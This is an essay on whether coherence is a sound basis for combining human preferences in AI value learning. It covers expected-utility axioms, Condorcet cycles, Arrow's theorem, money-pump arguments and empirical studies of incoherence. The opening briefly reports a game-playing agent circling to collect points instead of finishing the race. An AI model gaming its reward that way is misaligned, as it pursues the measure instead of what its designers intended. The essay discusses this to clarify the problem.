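# Is coherence a sound basis for combining human preferences in value learning?

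## What does it mean to combine human preferences coherently?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence, such as their choices, ratings or corrections, and then act on what it infers. The alternative is for designers to write down the system's goal in advance, which is hard to do well. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives the example of CoastRunners, a racing game in which an agent that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raises the same worry about superintelligent machines in *New report* (2015), which announces a paper on value learning by Nate Soares. Such a machine would act as its makers programmed it, which might not match what they intended.

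Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system observes someone acting and infers which numerical reward would make those actions the best ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, designers set the reward and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. The aim of the inverse methods is often imitation, which can at best match the person being copied. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger aim of learning a function that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable system could optimise it and do better for people than they could have done for themselves.

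Conflicts among preferences become hard to avoid when a system is meant to outperform a person rather than imitate them. An imitator can copy the person's contradictions, but a system meant to do better needs a standard for what counts as better, and a person who wants incompatible things has not provided one.

People often want incompatible things. A woman might want both evenings with her children and a promotion that would take those evenings away. If she ranks her children first on Sunday and the promotion first on Monday, a system that observes her on both days has evidence for each ranking. Her neighbours also disagree with her and with one another about schools, religion and what the town should build. Gabriel asks how anyone could choose values for AI amid such disagreement without some people imposing their views on others.

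*Combining individual preference utility functions* addresses the two conflicts in sequence, first synthesising each person's preferences and then combining the results across the population. An obvious way to combine them is to weight each person's preferences by their intensity, add them up and maximise the sum. But many people have preferences about how others behave or what they experience, as when someone wants a religion to spread, and it is unclear whether these should be included in the sum like any others.

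Many proposals settle both conflicts by requiring the result to be coherent. "Coherent" has several quite different meanings, and whether the requirement is reasonable depends on which one a proposal uses.

### Preferences, utility functions and aggregation rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preferring $A$ to $B$ as finding $A$ more desirable, or more worth choosing, than $B$. $A \succsim B$ means that a person finds $A$ at least as good as $B$. If $A \succsim B$ holds and $B \succsim A$ does not, the preference is strict, written $A \succ B$. If both hold, the person is indifferent, written $A \sim B$. Many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers take them to be judgements that explain choices, and on that view a learning system that has data only on choices must infer the preferences behind them.

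A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person likes better. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person can compare any two options and the comparisons never form a loop. These utilities are purely ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, so their averages are meaningless. For example, a coin flip between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and a flip between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the two averages.

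Decision theorists ask people about gambles to get numbers that can be averaged. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she has no preference. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it is at 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but her answers determine everything else.

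This procedure gives no way to compare two people's utilities. A second traveller might answer every question about gambles exactly as the first did, even if the first longs for Cardiff and the second only dreads it less than the other options. Adding their utilities together therefore requires an assumption about how much each person's unit of utility counts, which cannot be derived from their preferences.

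An aggregation rule turns several people's preferences into one ranking, choice or lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a function that assigns a collective output to every possible combination of individual inputs. If three voters choose between two options and none abstains, they can vote in eight ways, and a rule can assign the first option, the second or a tie to each of the eight. That makes $3^8 = 6561$ possible rules, including majority voting, always choosing what voter 2 wants, and choosing the option with fewer votes.

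Choosing one rule without being arbitrary means imposing further requirements. When there are three or more options, a natural requirement is that the collective preferences be consistent in the way a sensible person's are. Aggregation does not guarantee this. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science, defines aggregation rules in a way that leaves this open, noting that the collective preferences "may or may not inherit" the properties of the individual ones.

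### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

The most exact account of a coherent preference ordering goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published axioms for preferences over lotteries in 1944. A lottery is an option that yields outcomes with known probabilities. The lottery $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise, where $A$ and $C$ may themselves be lotteries.

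- Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. The person can compare any two lotteries, and ties are allowed.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Independence: for any $C$ and any $p$ with $0 < p \le 1$, $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$. Mixing the same thing into both sides does not change which side the person prefers.
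- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is a probability $p$ such that $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. Some gamble between the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that, for any lotteries $L$ and $M$,

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_k p_k\,u(O_k) \ \ge\ \sum_k q_k\,u(O_k),$$

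where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities that $L$ and $M$ give to outcome $O_k$. Each sum is an expected utility: the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. One can therefore represent a person who meets the axioms as someone who maximises expected utility. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

The proof follows the pattern of the holiday example. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble doesn't change the lottery's value, so every lottery is equivalent to a single chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. The person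 prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance. For the traveller above, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is equivalent to a chance of $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. She will therefore prefer a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam.

All four axioms have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory questions whether a person should be able to compare two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty, as completeness requires. Many philosophers think rationality constrains the judgements a person has but does not require anyone to form one. Larry Temkin and others argue against transitivity on the grounds that different features may matter in different comparisons. Speed might matter when comparing the first car with the second, safety when comparing the second with the third,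 and beauty when comparing the first with the third. John Broome replies that a full description of each car would already include whatever matters about it, and that transitivity is part of what "better" means. Continuity looks absurd to people who say no odds could make them risk their life for $10, but the same people would accept the small risk of dying while crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

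Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Here many people switch to the option that can pay $2,500. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so independence implies that they should not affect which option someone prefers. No utility function over the sums of money fits this pair of choices, yet many people who make both see nothing wrong with them on reflection.

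These disputes are about whether people ought to satisfy the axioms, whereas the theorem only establishes what follows if they do. Even *Why you must maximize expected utility*, which defends the conclusion in its title, raises the question of why anyone should want to follow the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an argument from the theorem to a norm of maximizing expected utility needs three premises. The theorem supplies the first, that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms can be represented by suitable utilities. The second, the "Rationality Condition", is that the axioms are the axioms of rational preference. The third, the "Reality Condition", is that a person who can be represented this way really has those utilities and really prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. The last two are controversial,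 and no theorem proves either of them. The Reality Condition is easier to overlook. The same choices also fit other descriptions, in which the person has different beliefs and does not maximize expected utility, so the fact that one description fits does not establish what the person actually believes and prefers.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that humans and AI systems should follow expected utility theory. It adds that a single utility scale neglects the possibility that some human values can't be measured against each other. If that is right, a value learner that must produce a complete ranking will include comparisons that the person never made.

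### Four senses of coherence

One sense of coherence, called consistency here, is that one person's preferences obey formal axioms such as transitivity. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. These preferences are inconsistent, but reversing any one of them would make them consistent. Three toppings can be strictly ranked in six consistent ways, and consistency favours none of them over the others. Nor does consistency rule out cruel preferences, such as a sadist's.

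Agreement is a relation between people. Three flatmates who all prefer onion pizza to no dinner agree on that point, even if they disagree about other things. Agreement can also be hypothetical. If two of them want mushrooms and the third wants onions, but all three would want onions if they knew the mushrooms had gone off, then only their idealised preferences agree.

Mutual support means that a person's attitudes give reasons for one another. If someone values friendship and honesty, and believes that friendship depends on trust and trust depends on honesty, each of these attitudes lends some support to another. Someone who values honesty, dislikes beetroot and collects stamps may have perfectly transitive preferences, but none of them supports another.

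Collective consistency applies the axioms to a group. For example, if a council's voting procedure ranks a library above a swimming pool, the pool above a car park, and the library above the car park, then the ranking it assigns to the council is transitive, even if the councillors strongly disagree with one another.

It is easy to suppose that these properties come together, and that a group of consistent people will at least have consistent preferences as a group. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents his discovery with three voters. Voter 1 ranks the options $A$, $B$, $C$ from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them $B$, $C$, $A$, and voter 3 ranks them $C$, $A$, $B$. Put each pair to a majority vote:

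| Vote | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ over $B$ | voters 1 and 3 | voter 2 |
| $B$ over $C$ | voters 1 and 2 | voter 3 |
| $C$ over $A$ | voters 2 and 3 | voter 1 |

Every vote goes two to one, and the majority preferences form a cycle. Each voter has a favourite, but the group has none, because whichever option it chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

Each of the three voters has consistent preferences, but majority rule combines them into inconsistent collective preferences. The voters also don't agree, since there is no pair of options that all three rank the same way. The rankings alone don't show whether each voter's preferences support one another.

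If voter 1 decides everything instead of the majority, the group's ranking becomes $A$, $B$, $C$, which is transitive even though the voters disagree as much as before. Nor does agreement guarantee a transitive ranking. If three diners all have the circular taste in pizza, they agree on every comparison, but each of them is inconsistent, and a majority vote among them reproduces the circle.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no procedure for combining preferences, including majority voting, always produces a consistent ranking while also meeting a short list of other conditions that look reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lists the requirement that the group's preferences form an ordering as a separate condition, called Social Ordering, so that one can ask what becomes possible without it. The claim that a group should have a transitive ranking at all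 also needs a reason.

### What coherence is for

People want coherence for several reasons, one of which is to prevent exploitation. If the diner with the circular tastes has a slice of mushroom pizza, they will pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accept a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, ending up with the original slice and a penny less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent welcomes one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Coherence is also supposed to make behaviour interpretable, so that an observer can infer aims from actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that utilities derived from someone's choices need not be the person's actual desires, but suggest that they may well be the best explanation of those choices. A third reason is to give a system a stable target,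 because a system that pursues a circular ranking has a reason to leave every option it reaches. Some people also look to coherence for legitimacy, on the grounds that if an AI acts only on wishes that people share, nobody has imposed anything on anyone. This is part of the reasoning behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act where people's idealised wishes agree. Gabriel's version of the aim is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.

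These jobs require different properties. Avoiding the lost penny requires consistency in one agent's preferences. Legitimacy, on the account just given, requires agreement among many people, which a perfectly consistent dictator does not provide. An argument that inconsistent people lose money therefore does not yet establish that a group needs a transitive ranking, still less that an AI should wait until everybody agrees. Because individual consistency, a transitive group ranking and agreement among people are all called "coherence", a reason for wanting the first can easily be mistaken for a reason for wanting the other two.

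### Three ways to argue in a circle

A justification for coherence can also fail by assuming the coherence that it was supposed to establish.

The plainest way to beg the question is to include the conclusion among the premises. Suppose someone argues that the values an AI learns must be consistent because otherwise no utility function could represent them. It's true that no utility function could, but this only helps persuade readers who already think the values should fit a utility function, which amounts to thinking they should be consistent. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem makes this mistake easy because it proves that preferences satisfy its axioms exactly when they have an expected-utility representation. A sceptic about expected utility can accept the proof and conclude that rationality doesn't require one of the axioms, as many people do after considering Allais's lottery tickets.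 Persuading the sceptic requires independent support for the axioms. The story of the diner is an attempt to provide it, and its worth depends on whether it tacitly assumes the same axioms.

A method can also assume the consistency it is used to demonstrate. Suppose a form asks people to list their first, second and third favourite toppings. Every completed form will show a transitive ranking, even if the person's tastes are circular, because the form has no room for any other answer. The forms are therefore no evidence that people's tastes are transitive. Similarly, if a procedure for inverse reinforcement learning always returns a reward function, the fact that it returned one for a certain person is no evidence that the person was pursuing one. Testing whether people are consistent requires a method that could show that they are not.

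Some rules for combining preferences are endorsed only when the rule itself is used to choose. Suppose five people must choose between majority vote and letting the oldest decide, and can settle the matter only by using one of these two rules. Three of them favour majority vote, while the oldest favours letting the oldest decide. Majority vote would then select majority vote, and the oldest person would select rule by the oldest, although the people and their preferences are the same in both cases. The fact that a rule selects itself therefore cannot show that it is the right one, since a rival rule may also select itself.

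Testing whether a rule endorses itself can still be informative, because a rule can fail. If one of the three changes her mind, so that a majority now wants the oldest to decide, majority voting would abolish itself. That is a problem for anyone who defends majority voting on the ground that the majority should have its way, but not for someone who defends rule by the oldest. The test can therefore narrow the choice of rules, even if more than one passes. It also bears on stability, since such a group would not keep majority voting for long if it applied the rule to its own constitution. How much it matters that a rule for combining preferences endorses itself depends on how easily the rule could have failed the test and how many incompatible rules would also have passed.

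## Do exploitation arguments show that preferences should be consistent?

Philosophers use money pumps to argue for the axioms of consistency without assuming them. The premises concern trades and losses rather than utility functions, so someone could accept them while doubting transitivity. Whether the argument works depends mostly on why the final loss should count against the person who suffers it.

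### A pump that costs three cents

A cycle of preferences can arise from ordinary tastes. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book defending the axioms of expected utility theory, describes a coffee drinker choosing between one lump of sugar ($A$), two lumps ($B$) and three ($C$). She can't taste a difference of one lump and wants to eat less sugar, so she prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers $C$ to $A$.

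Suppose she will pay one cent to swap any cup for one she prefers, and she starts with $A$. A trader offers her $C$ in exchange for $A$ and a cent, then $B$ for $C$ and a cent, then $A$ for $B$ and a cent. She accepts each time and ends up with $A$ again and three cents less, and the trader can then repeat the same offers.

As an argument against cyclic preferences, the story has these steps:

1. She prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$.
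2. Each preference is strong enough to be worth a cent to her.
3. She accepts any trade that gives her something she prefers to what she has.
4. She therefore ends up with $A$ and three cents less, and she prefers plain $A$ to that.
5. It is irrational to pay, knowingly, for something one could have kept for free.
6. The fault lies in her preferences and not in her way of trading. Preferences that force someone to act irrationally in one possible situation are irrational everywhere, even if she never meets a trader.

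If all six steps are true, cyclic preferences are irrational. None of the steps mentions transitivity, so the argument does not beg the question in the most obvious way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a diner with circular preferences among pizzas, who loses a penny in the same way on each round of trades. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* he calls this a "dominated strategy", because the diner could do strictly better by keeping the first slice. If a penny seems too trivial to matter, he suggests thinking of it as the irrecoverable time spent swapping slices. He concludes that an agent that never defeats itself in ways like this must look from the outside as if it were maximising expected utility. He concedes in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist, not proofs of it.

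Step 3 is easy to attack. If the coffee drinker knows all three offers in advance, she can see that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would leave her with $A$ and three cents less. She would rather have $C$ and one cent less, so she pays a cent for $C$, the sweet cup, and refuses the second trade. She ends up with something she prefers to what she started with.

Gustafsson avoids this problem by changing the order of the offers. The trader first offers to take a cent and go away, leaving her with $A$. If she refuses, he will offer to swap $A$ for $B$, and if she refuses that, to swap $A$ for $C$. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take $C$. Knowing this, she would take $B$ at the second offer, because she prefers $B$ to $C$. So if she refuses to pay at the start, she will end up with $B$, and she prefers $A$ minus a cent to $B$. She therefore pays, although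 she could have kept $A$ for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Arguably, she does nothing wrong here, since she can't trust herself to refuse the later offers. Gustafsson agrees that her first choice is reasonable given her preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves because the cycle prevents her from ending up with $A$ for free.

She could also deny that she has gone in a circle. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where she began, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited her, because she wanted the trip. Grace also imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for the morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. If the program's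 only preferences are for its user to have gym access and money, it has wasted a dollar a week. But the same purchases would fit a more unusual set of preferences under which nothing was wasted.

If an agent may describe outcomes as finely as it likes, no behaviour violates any axiom. Gustafsson therefore adds a restriction that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This saves the argument, but it relies on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, which the axioms don't supply. A learning system would need that judgement too. For example, if someone travels through Paris and returns to where she started, the system has to know whether she wanted to see Paris before it can tell whether she ended up with the same outcome she began with.

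### Is the loss bad by the agent's own lights?

Grace doubts that an incoherent agent should necessarily want to reform by its own standards. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the main author, suggests that the agent might conclude that losing money is good, rather than that its preferences need fixing, because the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that are each good.

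The objection is easiest to see in symbols. Let $A-3$ stand for having $A$ and three cents less, and likewise for the others. The coffee drinker's three trades show that she prefers $C-1$ to $A$, $B-2$ to $C-1$, and $A-3$ to $B-2$. Her critic adds that she prefers $A$ to $A-3$. Together these give

$$A-3 \ \succ\ B-2 \ \succ\ C-1 \ \succ\ A \ \succ\ A-3.$$

The preference that is supposed to count against her, $A \succ A-3$, is one of four that form a cycle. If the critic tells her to give up one of her original preferences for the sake of this one, she can ask why she shouldn't give this one up for the sake of the other three. Keeping $A$ would not satisfy all her preferences either, since she could have had $C-1$, which she prefers. Whichever of the four options she ends up with, she has passed up one she likes better. The critic needs a further reason to treat $A \succ A-3$ as decisive.

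The objection has a limit, because inferring that the whole series of exchanges is good from the fact that each one is good requires transitivity. Someone who rejects transitivity can like every step and still dislike the result. Grace's point therefore shows that we can't tell from the set of preferences alone which of them is the mistake, but it doesn't show that $A-3$ is the better holding.

### Reasons to treat the loss as decisive

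One reason is that $A-3$ is worse than $A$ in a respect she cares about and better in none. In each of the other three links, both options are better in some way. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example that isolates this kind of failure. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three fewer apples and the same number of oranges. We can therefore criticise her trades without knowing how many apples an orange is worth, as long as more apples are better than fewer.

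The coffee drinker's cycle is also less symmetrical than it looks. The four options make six pairs, of which the chain above covers only four. The missing comparisons are $A$ with $B-2$ and $C-1$ with $A-3$, and she presumably prefers the first in each, since she already preferred $A$ to $B$ and $C$ to $A$. So she prefers $A$ to $A-3$ and also to $B-2$, the only option that $A-3$ is preferred to. No other pair is related in this way. Gustafsson discusses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which rejects an option if another available option is preferred to it and to everything it is preferred to. Among the four, the rule rejects only $A-3$, and it does so without assuming transitivity. That seems to me a fair answer to the charge that singling out the loss is arbitrary.

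Dominance is still a norm added to her preferences, though, and it applies only to what she ends up with. She could satisfy it by giving up the cycle, or by keeping the cycle and refusing to finish with a dominated option. Gustafsson's reordered offers rule out the second response only if she decides on each offer by comparing the options still available. He calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and much of what follows depends on it.

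Another reason to be consistent is that people usually agree they don't want to waste things. Yudkowsky imagines Robert, a hospital administrator who values every life equally and wants to save as many as he can on a fixed budget. If Robert spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, and declines to spend $10,000 on hygiene training that would save a hundred patients, he fails by his own standard, even though no trader has exploited him. This argument is persuasive because it starts from an aim that Robert has. But it also makes consistency a means to that aim, so someone with other aims may need less consistency, or need it in different choices.

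A different kind of reply appeals to selection pressure. Grace describes three ways it might work. Agents may reform themselves to stop losing things, designers may prefer agents that don't waste resources, and consistent agents may outcompete the others. It is unclear how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts, the threat of loss can change an agent from within only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, faces a realistic chance of losing enough to care, sees the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its preferences. Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent about Allais's lotteries after hundreds of thousands of years.

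Even if exploitation put strong pressure on agents to be consistent, that would only show that we should expect them to be consistent, not that they should be. Shops that overcharge tourists may outlast honest ones, but that is no reason to overcharge tourists. Similarly, if inconsistent agents tend to disappear, that matters for forecasting how advanced AI will behave, but it doesn't show that a person with circular preferences has made a mistake, or that an AI should correct her.

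### Is it irrational to have no preference?

There are money pumps for other axioms too. In Yudkowsky's version of Allais's lotteries, a switch can be set to $1 million or to a 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts at $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether the player gets whatever the switch is set to or nothing. Before the toss, many people would pay a penny to move the switch to the larger prize, since the coin makes both prizes uncertain anyway. If they win the toss, they would pay another penny to switch back to the sure million. Someone who foresees the second payment can avoid both by leaving the switch alone. Gustafsson therefore constructs a longer version in which the agent knows every offer but still pays at the outset, and gets less than it could have kept however the chance events turn out. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump.

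Completeness needs separate treatment because someone can have incomplete preferences without having any that conflict. Suppose the woman from the previous section, who wants both a promotion ($A$) and evenings with her children ($B$), prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a small bonus to the promotion would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the bonus, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, meaning she does not find either option at least as good as the other. The gap also remains if the promotion comes with slightly lower pay ($A^-$). She prefers $A$ to $A^-$ but has no preference between $B$ and either of them.

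This pattern fits a person who judges by several standards at once. Suppose one of her utility functions gives $A$, $A^-$ and $B$ the values 10, 9 and 2, while another gives them 2, 1 and 10. She prefers one option to another only when both functions rank it higher. Both rank $A$ above $A^-$, so she prefers $A$ to $A^-$. But the first ranks both of these above $B$ and the second ranks both below it, so she has no preference between $B$ and either of them. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) derives a representation of this kind, usually with infinitely many functions, for choices in a quantum setting. It quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, even as a norm.

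A pump for her would start with her holding $A$. Someone offers to swap it for $B$, and she may accept because she doesn't prefer $A$ to $B$. He then offers to swap $B$ for $A^-$, and she may accept again because she doesn't prefer $B$ to $A^-$. If she accepts both swaps, she ends up with $A^-$ when she could have kept $A$.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. The theorems people cite for this claim establish other things. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that certain sets of bets guarantee a loss, constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky thinks is the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences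 over outcomes.

Thornley also argues that the woman can avoid the pump by following a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she refuses $A^-$ after giving up $A$ for $B$. She loses nothing by refusing, because she doesn't prefer $A^-$ to $B$.

The policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its offers and its own responses. Suppose the agent has turned down $X$ and must now choose between $Y$ and $Z$. It would have turned down $X$ only if at least one of $Y$ and $Z$ was not worse than $X$. The policy could force it to act against a preference only by forbidding $Y$ as worse than $X$ when $Z$ is worse than $Y$. But then, by transitivity, $Z$ is also worse than $X$, so the agent would not have turned down $X$.

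One critic replied that theorems always have assumptions, and offered a short theorem about money pumps. Let $m(X,Y)$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from $X$ to $Y$, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent. If no round trip has a positive total, then whenever $m(A,B)$ and $m(B,C)$ are positive, $m(C,A)$ must be negative, since otherwise going from $A$ to $B$ to $C$ and back to $A$ would cost the agent money. The proof is sound and connects exploitation with consistency. But it rules out only cycles, which is far short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility, and it assumes that the agent has a price for every swap, which someone with a preferential gap may not have.

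Gustafsson had already given an argument for completeness that avoids the weakness of the simple pump, in which the woman might stop at $B$ and never lose anything. Suppose again that she has $A$, and that she will face these offers in order until she accepts one:

1. Pay one cent and keep $A$.
2. Pay two cents and keep $A$.
3. Swap $A$ for $B$.
4. Swap $A$ for $B$ and pay a cent.

Gustafsson argues that she shouldn't give up a guaranteed outcome if doing so might leave her with a worse version of it and can't bring her anything she prefers. She might accept or refuse the fourth offer. She should therefore take $B$ at the third, because refusing might leave her with $B$ minus a cent. That makes the second offer a choice between $A$ minus two cents and $B$, and she might choose either. So she should pay one cent at the first offer, because refusing might leave her with $A$ minus two cents.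 Had she refused all four offers, she would have kept $A$ without paying anything.

Thornley's policy protects her here as well. Once she has refused to pay one cent, she won't pay two, and once she has refused $B$, she won't accept $B$ minus a cent, so she can refuse the first offer without risk. The disagreement is therefore about Decision-Tree Separability, which rules out considering what she turned down earlier. Gustafsson says an option she can no longer have is a sunk cost and shouldn't influence her. But honouring sunk costs is normally a mistake because it leads people to choose something they like less, such as sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Thornley's policy doesn't lead the agent to do this, because it only settles choices on which she has no preference.

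The coffee drinker can use the policy to avoid exploitation only by acting against a preference. After swapping $A$ for $C$, she would have to refuse $B$ because it is worse than the $A$ she gave up, even though she prefers $B$ to $C$. The woman with a preferential gap only has to remember what she has turned down. The case against cycles is therefore stronger than the case for completeness, and incomplete preferences are a defensible option.

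Real people's preferences may be both incomplete and intransitive. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental data in which the two appear together. The standard alternatives to expected utility theory drop one axiom and keep the other. Models that drop both are coherent in principle, but nobody has yet put one in the form that the main theories of risk share, or tested it against data. Thornley's policy assumes transitive strict preferences, so it offers no guarantee to people like this.

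Gaps can also look like cycles to an observer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting preference data for AI systems, which makes people choose between two options without letting them say that the options are incomparable. The paper argues that this can make a fully rational person appear less than rational. For instance, if the woman has to choose, she might pick $B$ over $A$ on one occasion and $A^-$ over $B$ on another. Together with her real preference for $A$ over $A^-$, these choices form a cycle, even though she made both choices only because she had to pick something.

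### Do people pay for being inconsistent?

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), looked for people who had become money pumps. They found 107 articles on the subject, none of which showed anyone being continually exploited through intransitive choices. They also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Of the ten studies the researchers suggested, only one deserved a closer look, and its bets were hypothetical.

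The evidence is better on preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on another. Someone might choose lottery A over lottery B, but price A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles that Arkes and colleagues found on reversals and related effects, only four tested whether people bore a cost like this. In one, reversals fell from a third of responses to fewer than 5% after nine rounds of such trading. In another, one group's reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In a third study, trading reduced the cost of each reversal by 39% but not the number of reversals.

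These results support the reply that people endorse not losing. When shown what a reversal cost them, most participants changed their answers rather than deciding that the loss was fine because they had liked each trade. But this was a conflict between choosing and pricing, so it isn't clear that people with a three-way cycle would do the same. Arkes and colleagues also warn that a lack of evidence that inconsistency harms people is not evidence that it is harmless. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, and those who found none may have had trouble publishing.

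Inconsistency can even accompany good results. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 800 participants in which those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't. They also cite a model of a foraging animal that must avoid both starvation and predators. At some levels of energy reserves, its best choices among three feeding sites form a cycle. But the animal's choices all serve a single aim, staying alive, and the sites are only means to it, so the cycle is a weaker objection to transitivity than it appears. An observer who assumed that the animal valued the sites themselves would infer cyclic preferences, even though its goal was consistent.

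Consistent beliefs do not guarantee good decisions either. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied men's beliefs about a prostate cancer screening test and whether they had taken it, and found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. Among the 125 academics in the study, most of them economists, there was zero correlation between how consistent and how accurate a person's beliefs were. The study tested the consistency of beliefs, not preferences, so it is only indirectly relevant to money pumps.

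These points weaken the practical case for consistency, because a designer who wants an AI to make people's preferences consistent to protect them from exploitation needs evidence that they would otherwise be exploited. The points do not refute Gustafsson's argument, which he says is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

### What a value learner can conclude

An AI making the coffee could know about the cycle, accept every step of the money-pump argument, and still not know how much sugar to use. As with the diner's pizza toppings, reversing any one of her three preferences would remove the cycle, and whether she gets one lump, two or three depends on which one the AI reverses. The money-pump argument is no reason to choose one reversal over another.

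Grace guesses that agents that reform themselves will tend to end up close to where they started. For example, a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on exactly twelve. Grace's guess may be right, and staying close to what a person already wants may be a good policy. But ten or fifteen would stop the losses equally well, so the threat of exploitation gives no reason to choose twelve. The coffee drinker's judgment after thinking about her sweet tooth and her health is a much better guide to how to repair her preferences than the fact that she could lose three cents.

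An AI that acts for her does have a reason to avoid trades that leave her poorer and no better off, since they waste her money and give her good grounds to complain. But it can avoid them without making her preferences consistent. Where she has a preferential gap, it can follow Thornley's policy and keep track of what it has turned down. Where her preferences form a cycle, it can ask her, or decline to pay for a cup she has already given up.

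Her vulnerability also does not entitle the AI to change what she wants. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) criticises a similar argument in public policy, that authorities should steer people's choices because their reasoning is systematically flawed and hard to correct. The trading experiments suggest that people can often correct themselves once they see the cost. An AI could tell the coffee drinker that a trader is exploiting her, or refuse to deal with him, and leave her tastes alone. Changing them would need a separate justification, such as her consent.

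## Are human preferences consistent, or does the learning model make them look so?

An AI can leave the coffee drinker's cyclic tastes alone only if it detects the cycle, and the usual methods of learning preferences cannot detect one. They fit a utility or reward function to a person's choices, and any such function ranks the options consistently, even if the choices were inconsistent.

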